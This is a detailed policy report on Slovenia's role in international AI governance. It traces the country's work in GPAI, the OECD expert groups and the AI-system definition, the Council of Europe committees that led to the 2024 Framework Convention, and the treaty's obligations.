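# Slovenia's AI diplomacy in the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

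## The four bodies, who speaks for Slovenia, and what the records can show

Slovenia is a Central European country of about two million people and a member of the European Union, whose law, including the AI Act, binds it directly. Beyond the EU, it takes part in international work on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through four bodies: the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the United Nations. Slovenia was one of GPAI's fifteen founding members in 2020. A Slovenian chaired the Council of Europe committee that did the preparatory work for the first binding AI treaty, and in 2024 and 2025 the country held an elected seat on the UN Security Council. This is a lot of presence for a small state, but whether it amounted to influence depends partly on what the four bodies can do.

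### What each body can do about AI

GPAI runs projects. It grew out of a Canadian and French initiative within the G7 and started on 15 June 2020. The Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India*, a press release on the December 2023 meeting, shows how GPAI typically works. Experts sit in working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and data governance, government representatives discuss themes for future work, and ministers adopt a declaration. None of this binds a state, because working group reports are advice and ministerial declarations are political promises that no court enforces. Since July 2024 GPAI has been housed together with the OECD's own AI work.

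The OECD's founding convention allows it to take decisions that bind its members, but it issued its AI Principles of May 2019 as a recommendation, which is voluntary. Any pressure to follow them comes from comparison between countries. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) collects national policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which makes it easy to spot a government that promises a lot and does little.

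The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states in Strasbourg, makes treaties. Each state has one vote in its highest body, the Committee of Ministers, so Slovenia's vote formally counts as much as Germany's. Seats in the parliamentary assembly follow population, and Slovenia has three representatives there, according to the Government of Slovenia. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, but is bound only once it ratifies. Slovenia's National Assembly normally handles ratification, so diplomats cannot commit the country alone. Slovenia has joined over 100 conventions, according to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General to address Bled Strategic Forum on renewing democracy* (2026). The organisation's AI treaty, the Framework Convention, dates from 2024. Since 1 January 2026, a new steering committee on digital technologies, the CDNET, has had the task of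 overseeing how states carry out the organisation's main AI instruments, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

Most of the United Nations' work on AI is debate. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. The UN Charter does, however, oblige every member state to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. An elected member such as Slovenia can vote, speak and take a turn as president, but has no veto. It can also call an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of Council members that produces no decision. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has its own voluntary recommendation on the ethics of AI.

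### Who acts for Slovenia

The foreign ministry speaks for Slovenia most often. Ambassador Tadej Rupel, National Coordinator for External Aspects of Digitalisation, AI and Cyber Security, spoke for the country at GPAI in New Delhi in December 2023. The ministry also takes part in the debate at home. It organised the fifth national AI conference with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Fifth national conference on artificial intelligence* (2026).

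The technical knowledge lies with whichever department runs digital policy, and that has changed three times since 2020. At first it was the Ministry of Public Administration. Urumović (2026) describes the later changes in *Digitalizacija med prioritetami vlade, a brez samostojnega resorja*. Janez Janša's previous government set up an office for digital transformation under Mark Boris Andrijanič. Robert Golob's government turned the office into a full ministry, led first by Emilija Stojmenova Duh and then by Ksenija Klampfer. Janša's new government abolished the ministry in 2026 and moved its work to the Ministry of the Interior and Public Administration under Franci Matoz. The Ministry of Justice is also relevant, since a treaty on human rights and the rule of law falls within its field.

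Slovenia's president has little executive power but can bring people together. President Nataša Pirc Musar held a forum on AI on 7 May 2026, with ten experts on three panels, and promised in the forum's report to take their recommendations seriously.

Researchers also speak for Slovenia, above all those at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, and they stay on when ministers leave. In November 2025 Golob consulted Sašo Džeroski, who heads a department at the institute, on the future of science and AI, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Consultation with the Prime Minister* (2025). A year later Janša's government put Džeroski on its own advisory council. Two of the Slovenian experts from GPAI's working groups, Marko Grobelnik and Ivan Bratko, are also members, according to the list in Reporter's *To je ekipa, ki bo Janši svetovala o umetni inteligenci in digitalizaciji*.

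### The domestic base

Slovenian AI research goes back to the 1970s. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists the country's centres of AI research as the Jožef Stefan Institute, university departments in Ljubljana, Maribor and Nova Gorica, and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a Ljubljana centre under the auspices of UNESCO. At IRCAI's launch in 2021, Boštjan Koritnik, then minister of public administration, presented the centre as a reward for more than 40 years of research, according to talking points that IRCAI published. On 27 May 2021 the government adopted the NpUI, a national AI programme to 2025 with a budget of about €110 million. International cooperation was the ninth of its ten goals, and officials have since cited the programme as the reason for presenting Slovenia's work at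 GPAI.

Its successor, which runs to 2030, goes further and makes international standing one of five strategic goals. Golob's government adopted it on 5 March 2026, as the Government of Slovenia's *193rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2026) records. The text of the strategy, the Government of Slovenia's *NsUI 2030*, calls for the country to seek a leading role in selected organisations and initiatives, such as the OECD's policy observatory, GPAI, UNESCO's recommendation and the bodies that write technical standards. These examples omit the Council of Europe, which is odd because the most senior post a Slovenian has held in this field is chair of its AI committee. The strategy also commits Slovenia to argue abroad for standards that protect workers' rights, cultural diversity, copyright and the integrity of the media.

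The same chapter lists weaknesses, including poor coordination between the ministries that attend international forums, a shortage of permanent diplomats and experts in key organisations, and the difficulty of keeping work going when political priorities change.

### What changed in 2026

The government setting these priorities changed soon afterwards. On 4 June 2026 parliament returned Janša to power for the fourth time, according to HNonline's *Janša sa štvrtýkrát vracia v Slovinsku k moci* (2026). The vote on his cabinet was 49 to 30, according to the Siol news article *Janez Janša po prvi seji vlade razkril, kaj bodo storili*.

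So far the new government has changed the organisation of AI policy more than its content. The interior ministry told Urumović in July that digital transformation was still a priority and that work had begun on an action plan for 2027 and 2028. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry wanted a central office for digital policy and AI, whose duties would include drafting Slovenian positions, but the ministry was not considering any new structures. The March strategy had given the digital ministry nine months to write an action plan, but that ministry ceased to exist well before the December deadline.

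In November the government set up a 48-member Strategic Council for AI and Digitalisation, chaired by Andrijanič, to place Slovenia among Europe's five most digitally advanced countries by 2031. At the first session, according to Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026), Janša cited Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could become smarter than people within ten years. He argued that recent changes had overtaken the previous government's digital strategy, and wanted the council to help supplement it and look for solutions already working elsewhere. The six working groups cover the digital state, health, schools, cyber security, AI in business and the business environment. None covers diplomacy, although Janša also expected the council to prepare the ground for European and global rules. The first package of measures is due by early March 2027.

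None of this amounts to a new Slovenian position in any of the four bodies, and there may not be much time to develop one. Primorski dnevnik's *Zavrnjen ključni zakon slovenske vlade* (2026) reports that Golob called for early elections after voters rejected one of the government's main laws on 6 December.

| Date | Event | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The OECD adopts its AI Principles | Marjan Šarec |
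| September 2019 | The Council of Europe sets up the CAHAI, a committee to study an AI treaty | Marjan Šarec |
| 15 June 2020 | Slovenia and fourteen other founding members launch GPAI | Janez Janša |
| 27 May 2021 | The government adopts the NpUI | Janez Janša |
| July to December 2021 | Slovenia holds the presidency of the Council of the EU | Janez Janša |
| Early 2022 | A new committee, the CAI, takes over from the CAHAI to negotiate the treaty | Janez Janša |
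| 12–13 December 2023 | Rupel represents Slovenia at GPAI's New Delhi summit | Robert Golob |
| 1 January 2024 | Slovenia begins two years on the UN Security Council | Robert Golob |
| 5–6 February 2024 | Slovenia hosts UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI | Robert Golob |
| May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the Framework Convention | Robert Golob |
| July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD join their AI work | Robert Golob |
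| 5 March 2026 | The government adopts the AI strategy to 2030 | Robert Golob |
| 4 June 2026 | Parliament confirms a new cabinet | Janez Janša |
| 20 November 2026 | The Strategic Council for AI and Digitalisation first meets | Janez Janša |

### What the records can show

Speeches and press releases are good evidence of the view a government wanted others to hear, but weak evidence of anything else. The New Delhi release, for instance, credits a Slovenian expert with co-chairing a working group "very successfully" without explaining what the success was. Some of these texts are not records of an event. Koritnik's talking points for the IRCAI launch include a phonetic spelling of "leverage" to help the speaker, so they are a script, and the minister may have departed from it.

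Minutes and participant lists are more dependable. They establish who held a post, who attended and what a committee decided. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), on the CDNET's first meeting that April, has a typical layout, listing the items discussed and the decisions of the committee as a whole. It is hard to tell from such a document which delegation persuaded the others. A treaty register covers even less, but it gives the dates on which a state signed and ratified a treaty, which settles whether the state is legally committed.

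Outside assessments rely partly on information from Slovenia itself, so they are not a fully independent check. The OECD based its country note on a 2024 survey and interviews with EU member states. Slovenia's own contact point supplied the entry on the NpUI in the OECD's policy database, OECD's *National AI programme of Slovenia* (2025), and an OECD analyst later updated it. Comparing the two sources still reveals a discrepancy. The database lists €110 million as the programme's annual spending, while the country note gives it as the budget for the whole programme. The estimate of €112.7 million for 2021 to 2026 supports the country note.

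### Post, position and influence

Accounts of small-state diplomacy often fail to distinguish between holding a post, stating a view and changing an outcome. A post, meaning an office or a seat, brings access. A chair also has some control over the agenda and the drafts, but has to look impartial and may owe the job more to personal standing than to nationality. Marko Bošnjak, a Slovenian judge, became president of the European Court of Human Rights in July 2024, but that does not make the court's judgments the work of the Slovenian government.

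A position is a view that someone states on Slovenia's behalf. Influence means that the result would have been different without Slovenia, which is much harder to establish. At New Delhi, Slovenia "welcomed" the themes proposed for GPAI's work in 2025. Because the themes had already been proposed, the match between Slovenia's view and the outcome is not evidence of influence. The same problem arises when Slovenia supports a position that the other EU states also support. Better evidence would be a dated Slovenian proposal that a later text or project takes up, or a delegate from another country who credits Slovenia.

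Such evidence is rare, and its absence doesn't prove that influence was absent. Much negotiation happens off the record, and a small delegation may do best by letting a larger one put its name to an idea. The government is itself cautious in its 2030 strategy, which lists among its challenges the unequal representation of smaller states in global decisions on AI and the difficulty of keeping strategic influence in bodies where technologically stronger countries predominate. Ministries also write such lists when they want more money, but an admission of weakness deserves more weight than a press release when the government is otherwise keen to advertise its standing.

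## GPAI and the OECD: founding membership, experts and ministers' statements

### How Slovenia became a founding member

By the time GPAI started in June 2020, the Canadian and French idea had spread beyond the G7. Fourteen states signed the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020): the G7 countries plus Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The EU was the fifteenth founder, although it had not yet formally joined. Slovenia had the smallest population of the fourteen states and was the only one that had joined the EU in 2004 or later.

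The founders promised to support responsible, human-centred AI that respects human rights and democratic values, as the OECD AI Principles describe them. They agreed to bring experts together in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19. A secretariat at the OECD in Paris would support GPAI as a whole, and centres in Montréal and Paris would help with the projects. Joining required little of members, because the statement contains no budget and sets no targets for them.

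It is not clear why Slovenia was among the founders. The Slovenian government's *Slovenia among the countries establishing the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* describes the partnership and lists the members but gives no reason. Anže Logar, then foreign minister, came closest to giving one in The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia co-launching global AI initiative*, where he said that Slovenia would be able to present its know-how and 40 years of AI research. His comment explains what Slovenia hoped to gain, but not why Canada and France wanted it as a founder.

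South Korea's entry is better documented. According to Jo's *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium*, the Korean government stated its interest on 28 May 2020, and France and Canada then approved it as a founding member. Eight countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, had signed up by the start of June. So the list was still open about two weeks before the launch, and a government could ask to join if France and Canada agreed. Korea had a good case, because its former vice-minister Min Won-ki had chaired both the OECD committee and the expert group behind the AI Principles. Slovenia had similar experience on a smaller scale. Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute had helped to lead part of the same expert group, and Gregor Strojin, a Slovenian state secretary, chaired the CAHAI. Slovenia may well have joined by the same route and for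 similar reasons, but this is a guess.

### The experts in the working groups

The government announced in 2020 that nine Slovenian experts would join the working groups, without naming them. It named four in its release on the December 2023 summit. Ivan Bratko of the University of Ljubljana worked on responsible AI, Grobelnik and Vili Podgorelec of the University of Maribor on innovation and commercialisation, and Maja Bogataj Jančič on data governance. It listed no one for the future of work. The number may be lower only because the other experts did not take part in the summit.

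Bogataj Jančič, a copyright expert, had the most senior role. She co-chaired the data governance group from 2020 to 2023 and then stayed on as a member, according to her profile at the Ljubljana Forum.

While she was co-chair, the group's work included a pilot study in Cameroon, published in October 2023, on people migrating because of climate change in the Lake Chad basin. AI can help predict extreme weather and the displacement that follows, but the affected communities have little say in how others collect and use data about them. The study examined the local data ecosystem and proposed a framework for giving these communities more say. It built on the group's earlier work on data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. A companion report published the same month offered a tool for measuring how well an organisation meets a community's idea of trustworthiness.

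It is hard to say how much of this was Slovenian. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists the reports without their authors, and a co-chair's influence could range from choosing the topic to running the meetings. The group's 2024 reports on copyright and generative AI are closer to Bogataj Jančič's field, but by then two others were co-chairs. According to a disclaimer on the same page, GPAI's members did not approve the reports, which therefore do not represent their positions. Slovenia's government can take credit for sending a capable expert, but the reports are neither Slovenian nor GPAI policy.

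### What Slovenia asked GPAI to do

Boštjan Koritnik, the minister of public administration, spoke for Slovenia at GPAI's online plenary on 4 December 2020. Koritnik (2020), in *The 2020 Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence plenary session*, argued that countries had to apply the OECD's principles in a unified way across the world, and that partial solutions were "not possible". The principles are voluntary, and he did not explain how this unity would come about. He wanted GPAI to focus on turning principles into concrete solutions. He also wanted technical standards that would help small companies enter the market, and offered Slovenia as a "link between various initiatives in the field of AI".

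GPAI later ran practical projects, but the founders had announced six months earlier that it would bridge the gap between theory and practice. Support for the OECD's principles was not new either, since Koritnik himself called it a key condition for joining. The offer to act as a link was more distinctive and had some basis. Strojin had presented the CAHAI's work to the OECD's AI experts that February, and Grobelnik came to represent Slovenia in GPAI, the CAHAI and the OECD's expert network. But Koritnik made no specific proposal for the link, such as a joint project or a regular meeting of the different bodies.

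In Paris in November 2021, he argued that people would use and trust AI only if it worked in their national language, according to *Use of national language as a key prerequisite for the public use*, from Slovenia's Ministry of Public Administration. He also wanted human rights safeguards in AI tools and policies from the start, and was delighted to learn that human rights would be one of GPAI's main priorities for 2022, which had evidently been decided before his speech. Language was a more Slovenian concern, and GPAI does not seem to have taken it up. Neither the data governance group's list of reports nor the list of key projects from the 2026 ministerial meeting includes anything on small languages, though these lists don't cover everything GPAI has done. The ministry's account presents language as Slovenia's own commitment and mentions no request for a GPAI project on it.

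Slovenia was more specific in December 2023, when Rupel went to New Delhi. It welcomed the themes of climate change, global health and sustainable agriculture, and asked GPAI's experts to give attention to a framework for using AI in global health. It also called for more projects on the problems of the Global South and for action on the digital divide with countries that still lacked cyberinfrastructure.

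Agriculture has received the most attention since then. The OECD's programme for GPAI's Belgrade summit in December 2024 included a session on AI in agriculture, the green transition and climate. GPAI's ministers met again in New Delhi in February 2026, and the co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), lists the effect of AI on agriculture among the key projects but does not name health. It also lists a policy toolkit that GPAI will develop with non-member countries, which is close to Slovenia's request on the Global South.

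This is the best match between a Slovenian speech and GPAI's later work, but it is weak evidence of influence because agriculture was already among the proposed themes. The Cameroon study came out two months before Rupel spoke, so GPAI was already working on problems of the Global South. According to the OECD, the Netherlands co-hosted its February 2026 event on AI and food systems in New Delhi.

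### The merger with the OECD and the value of being a founder

GPAI and the OECD announced at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 that they would combine their AI work under the GPAI name. The Slovenian government's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* welcomed the plan and noted that Slovenia was a founding member of GPAI, but did not say that Slovenia had helped bring about the merger.

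The new partnership began with 44 countries and now has 46, plus the EU. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a Council of ministers and senior stakeholders sets the general direction. The Plenary meets twice a year, approves the programme of work and decides on new members. A Steering Group of interested members prepares proposals between Plenary meetings. More than 500 experts advise them, and centres in Paris, Montréal and Tokyo help to test and expand projects. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts and pay €20,000 a year. All existing members must also agree.

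Founding status gives Slovenia no extra rights in this structure. It can block a new applicant, but so can Malta, which joined in 2026. Slovenia, an OECD member since 2010, would have become a member in 2024 anyway, because the merger brought in every OECD country, as the Belgrade declaration confirms (GPAI, 2024). The founders did get a four-year head start in the working groups. Serbia and Slovakia co-chaired GPAI at Belgrade, although neither was a founder. A place on the Steering Group probably matters more now than founding status, since that group prepares the proposals on which the Plenary decides.

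Slovenia's part in the ministerial meetings since the merger is unclear. The Belgrade meeting on 4 December 2024 was the GPAI Council's first since the announcement, according to its summary record (GPAI, 2025), and it produced a declaration. Two weeks later all the EU delegations, including Slovenia's, voted to approve the text as a non-binding instrument (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2024). In February 2025 Ksenija Klampfer, then digital minister, attended several meetings around the AI Action Summit in Paris and advocated ethical principles and inclusion, but CE Report's *Slovenia pushes for ethical AI at Paris summit* (2025) does not mention GPAI among them. The summary of the February 2026 Council, which Singapore and South Korea co-chaired, does not mention Slovenia. This omission means little, because the summary doesn't attribute views to other individual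 members either.

### Slovenian researchers at the OECD

Individual Slovenians have their strongest claim to influence at the OECD, whose rules separate the roles of experts and governments. In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to set up an expert group on the scope of possible AI principles. The group had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community (OECD, 2024). The committee then proposed a recommendation to the OECD Council, the decision-making body, which consists of ambassadors (OECD, *Guidelines for ONE AI members*, 2024). Slovenia supported the principles in May 2019 along with the other member countries.

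Slovenia also backed the observatory, OECD.AI, when it opened in February 2020. In *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for the OECD to look for synergies with the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the UN, an early version of the "link" that Koritnik offered ten months later. The Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory helped to prepare the observatory by building visualisations and the software behind them, which can analyse live data. The OECD's speaker profile *Marko Grobelnik* describes the laboratory as the observatory's "core technical partner".

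The data are meant to follow an innovation from the laboratory to the market and then into policy. A new technique might appear first in academic papers and open-source projects, then in patents, new companies, investments and job advertisements, and later in university courses, news coverage and laws. *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI* (Grobelnik, 2025) lists a source for each stage, including OpenAlex for papers, GitHub for software, LinkedIn for jobs and Event Registry for about a million news items a day. The order can differ, as it did with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, where media coverage came first, followed by projects, papers, patents and jobs.

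Governments learn about AI partly from such data, so the people who build the tools have some influence over what governments can easily learn. This influence is modest and rather technical, and it belongs more to the institute than to the Slovenian state.

The same institute supplies most of Slovenia's known experts at the OECD. Grobelnik represents the country in the network of AI experts. Dunja Mladenić, who heads the AI laboratory, is also a member (OECD, *Dunja Mladenić*), and Jan Jona Javoršek belongs to the group on computing power (OECD, *Jan Jona Javoršek*). Martin Marzidovsek combined research at the institute with advising the digital ministry and representing Slovenia in GPAI and the OECD (OECD, *Martin Marzidovsek*). This gives a small country continuity that its ministries lack, but also makes Slovenia's standing depend heavily on one institute.

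### How the definition of an AI system travelled

The OECD's definition of AI has become the usual starting point for laws on AI. According to the OECD's list of participants, Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, co-moderated the "What is AI" subgroup of the 2018 and 2019 expert group. Timotej Šooš of the Slovenian foreign ministry also contributed to the expert group. The group's paper set out a common understanding of what an AI system is, and the OECD says this work informed the recommendation that ministers adopted on 22 May 2019.

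The experts defined an "AI system" because "AI" alone was too vague for policy. In their scheme, a system takes in information about an environment, processes it with a model and produces an output that can affect the environment. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* gives credit scoring as an example. The system uses borrower data supplied by machines and rules supplied by people to recommend a score that helps a bank decide whether to approve a loan.

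In 2023 the OECD's member countries revised the wording. They were already preparing a five-year review of the principles, but brought the definition forward so that it would cover generative AI and so that the EU and Japan could align their own rules with it. The OECD explained the changes one by one:

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | A system can learn objectives that nobody programmed directly |
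| Operation | Makes outputs for given objectives | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Input, from people or machines, is central to how a system works |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Differences between systems | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment | Some systems keep changing in use |

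Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention follows the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word. Grobelnik's slides list the EU's AI Act, the G7 and the US standards agency NIST as adopters too. The AI Act does not match it exactly, because it includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped because a reader might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time.

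Grobelnik's post during the work on the first version is therefore documented, and he helped to run the discussion that produced the definition. It is not known which words were his, and not all the ideas were new. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions go back to the OECD, whose own definitions draw heavily on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. There is less evidence of Grobelnik's role in the 2023 revision. His slides explain the definition phrase by phrase, but they do not show that he proposed any of the changes or that Slovenia took the wording to the treaty negotiations in Strasbourg. The OECD wanted other bodies to use its text, and many of the states negotiating the treaty had already agreed to it.

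Critics of the definition include Sun and colleagues, who argue that the OECD made the boundary between a model and a system less clear over time. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, and in 2024 as a core component that produces outputs from inputs. The boundary matters because the AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, and a company that modifies one may not know which duties it has taken on. Even so, a Slovenian researcher helped moderate the discussion behind this widely copied text, which is a stronger claim to influence than any of the ministers' speeches, though the credit belongs more to the researcher than to Slovenia.

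### How the OECD rates Slovenia

Slovenia's presence in these expert groups is much stronger than its AI performance at home. In the AI chapter of the OECD's 2026 economic survey of Slovenia, Russo, Mollins and Rispal report that the country scores below the OECD average on the OECD.AI Index, which compares national AI ecosystems. Some of the index's indicators come from OECD.AI (OECD, 2026), the observatory that Slovenian researchers helped to build. One component covers international cooperation, including AI initiatives and adherence to standards.

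Slovenia publishes more AI research per person than the OECD average and has good fibre networks and a national supercomputer, but it turns little of this into products. Its scores for AI patents, domestic models and venture capital are very low, and Russo and colleagues found no AI venture capital investment at all in 2024 or 2025. They also cite an OECD paper by Fonteneau and colleagues, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025), which estimated that Slovenia's total AI investment per person in 2023 was the lowest in the EU. Businesses have taken up AI quickly, but mostly as ready-made tools, and only 18% of small firms use it. The government does better, scoring 0.63 for AI maturity against an average of 0.64, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence in government*.

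The survey is also relevant to the subject Koritnik raised in Paris in 2021. Slovenia has a reasonable number of datasets for training AI, but fewer of them include Slovenian than include the major languages.

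## The Council of Europe: from chairing the committee to the treaty

### A Slovenian in the chair

The Committee of Ministers set up the CAHAI in September 2019 to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee had to build on the Council of Europe's own standards and take account of existing treaties, according to the Council of Europe's official web page, *CAHAI*. All 47 member states at the time, including Russia, had seats, and six observer states, including the United States and Japan, also took part. The CAHAI could recommend a treaty but had no mandate to negotiate one.

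At its first meeting, in Strasbourg in November 2019, the committee elected Gregor Strojin as chair and Peggy Valcke, a Belgian law professor, as vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) gives neither the votes nor the names of any other candidates, so it is not clear why Strojin won. The size of his delegation does not explain it, as the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) includes only two Slovenians: Strojin, then state secretary at the Ministry of Justice, and Andrej Omerzel, an adviser to the minister. Germany had six participants and Spain eight.

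The chair's term was one year, renewable once, and Strojin stayed until the mandate ended in 2021. Slovenia changed governments in the meantime. By April 2022 he was a senior adviser at the Supreme Court and still led the Slovenian delegation, but the chairmanship seems to have depended more on him than on which government was in power.

### What the chair could decide

The chair ran the meetings and led the Bureau, a small group of elected members that prepared the committee's work. This gave Strojin some early control over the material. At its first meeting, the committee told the Bureau to map the existing laws and guidelines on AI, as well as the technology's risks and opportunities. The results were to be the starting point for the rest of the committee's work, including deciding whether to define AI and what kind of legal framework would suit it.

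The full committee made the decisions. It adopted the working methods, set the criteria for admitting observers and chose which other states, including Russia and Azerbaijan, could attend the Bureau's next meeting as non-voting participants. The only statements the minutes attribute to Strojin as chair thank the delegations, the secretariat, the French authorities and the Secretary General. Delegations proposed ideas for the study, but the minutes don't identify who proposed what.

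The CAHAI's documents therefore do not necessarily reflect Strojin's opinions, let alone Slovenian policy. The same is true of his April 2022 presentation, in which he reported the committee's conclusions.

Much of the detailed work took place in three groups. The policy development group met six times from September 2020, and the group for consultations and outreach met three times from October. The legal frameworks group met five times, starting only in February 2021, two months after the feasibility study. By then the committee was mostly discussing what a framework should contain rather than whether one was possible.

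### From the feasibility study to the "possible elements"

The CAHAI's feasibility study, adopted on 17 December 2020, examined how AI could interfere with specific rights. Software that predicts reoffending can affect a defendant's liberty and right to a fair trial. Facial recognition can intrude on private life, and a system trained on biased data can discriminate against some applicants for jobs or benefits. The study also considered harm to democracy, for example from disinformation aimed at particular voters.

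Human rights treaties apply to public authorities whether or not they use computers, and data protection law restricts the use of personal data. But the CAHAI found that no international treaty dealt specifically with AI, and that the general wording of existing treaties left gaps on matters such as human oversight and the transparency of automated decisions. For example, a person may have the right to challenge a decision but be unable to exercise that right because nobody can explain how the system reached its result.

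The committee weighed several ways to close the gaps. Amending existing treaties or adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would build on law that courts already know, but each existing treaty covers only some of the problems. A new convention could cover them together, though it would take years and bind only the states that ratified it. Guidelines would be quicker and easier to update, but nobody could enforce them. The CAHAI favoured a combination of binding general principles and more detailed instruments.

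It then consulted governments, companies, civil society and researchers. The committee's analysis of the replies is dated 23 June 2021 in the references on eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU information site. The outreach group's final meeting ended the same day, and the legal group had about five months left to use the results.

In its "possible elements" of December 2021, the CAHAI recommended a binding treaty that would apply to public bodies and private companies in all sectors. States would be able to ban or suspend uses that posed an unacceptable risk. The committee's examples included some biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. The committee left out national defence, which the Council of Europe's Statute places outside the organisation's remit, and did not settle how the treaty should treat national security.

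The best evidence of how much of this was due to Strojin is a line from the next committee's first meeting, which thanked him for his dedication and for "having ensured the attainment of its tasks". Committees usually thank a departing chair, so this is partly courtesy. It credits him with getting 47 states to finish the job on time, but not with any of the content.

### The handover and the arrival of the EU

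The CAI, the committee that would negotiate the treaty, first met in Rome on 4 to 6 April 2022. It elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, as chair and Strojin as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). Five of the nine members of the new Bureau, including both men, had served on the CAHAI's Bureau.

At the same meeting, the CAI's delegations, including Slovenia's, unanimously recommended that the new instrument be legally binding and open to states outside the Council of Europe. The committee also asked its chair, the Swiss diplomat Schneider, to prepare a draft text before the September meeting. This was probably the most valuable task any chair had in the whole process, because delegations would start from his wording. Strojin had chaired the earlier stage, when states worked out what they might want.

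On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" with a binding instrument, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)414* (2022) records. The European Commission responded in August with its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which asked the EU's member states for authority to negotiate on behalf of the Union.

The legal argument rests on a rule in the EU treaties that only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. The planned convention overlapped heavily with the AI Act, which the EU was negotiating at the same time. If the 27 member states had each accepted their own obligations under the convention, these might have conflicted with the Act.

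The EU member states took a while to agree. In October the presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated a compromise text with two options, the *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). On 21 November 2022 the states authorised the Commission to negotiate. By then the CAI had held two of the ten meetings that led to the treaty.

Slovenia still had some ways to influence the negotiations after that. According to EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022), the Commission's own proposal required it to consult a special committee of the Council during the negotiations. Slovenia could also speak to the Commission directly, and it had the CAI's vice-chair, at least for the first year. But a successful Slovenian argument would now reach Strasbourg as the EU's position, without being attributed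 to Slovenia. Switzerland, Schneider's country, was outside the EU and could still argue in its own name.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. Tanja Fajon, then Slovenia's foreign minister, welcomed it that month. Her welcome makes the government's position clear, but it came after the text was finished.

In August the EU's member states voted on whether the Union should sign the treaty. Twenty-four delegations voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union, whose notice does not name the three. Slovenia therefore either voted in favour or abstained. Unlike France and Portugal, it did not attach a statement with its concerns.

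### What the treaty requires

The treaty sets out principles and leaves most of the detail to each state. It requires parties to take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability throughout the life of an AI system (Council of Europe, 2024). They must assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and reassess them as a system changes. Where a system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must have enough information to contest a decision based on it, and a way to complain to an authority. Each party must also have an independent body to check compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

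Much of the treaty's wording is soft. Parties must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and various duties apply only "as appropriate". The treaty is weaker on bans than the CAHAI's elements. It obliges each party to assess whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium, but a party that concludes they do not has met this obligation.

The bigger change concerns private companies, which the CAHAI wanted to cover under the same framework as public bodies. The final text applies in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, so technology firms in different member states can have quite different duties.

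A party to the treaty does not have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had attended the CAHAI's first meeting, criticised its security exemption and its lighter scrutiny of companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned in March 2024 that the treaty's general and declaratory provisions would lead states to apply them differently. Portugal, by contrast, objected in its statement on the EU's signature that the security exemption was not total, and recalled that national security is the sole responsibility of each EU member state.

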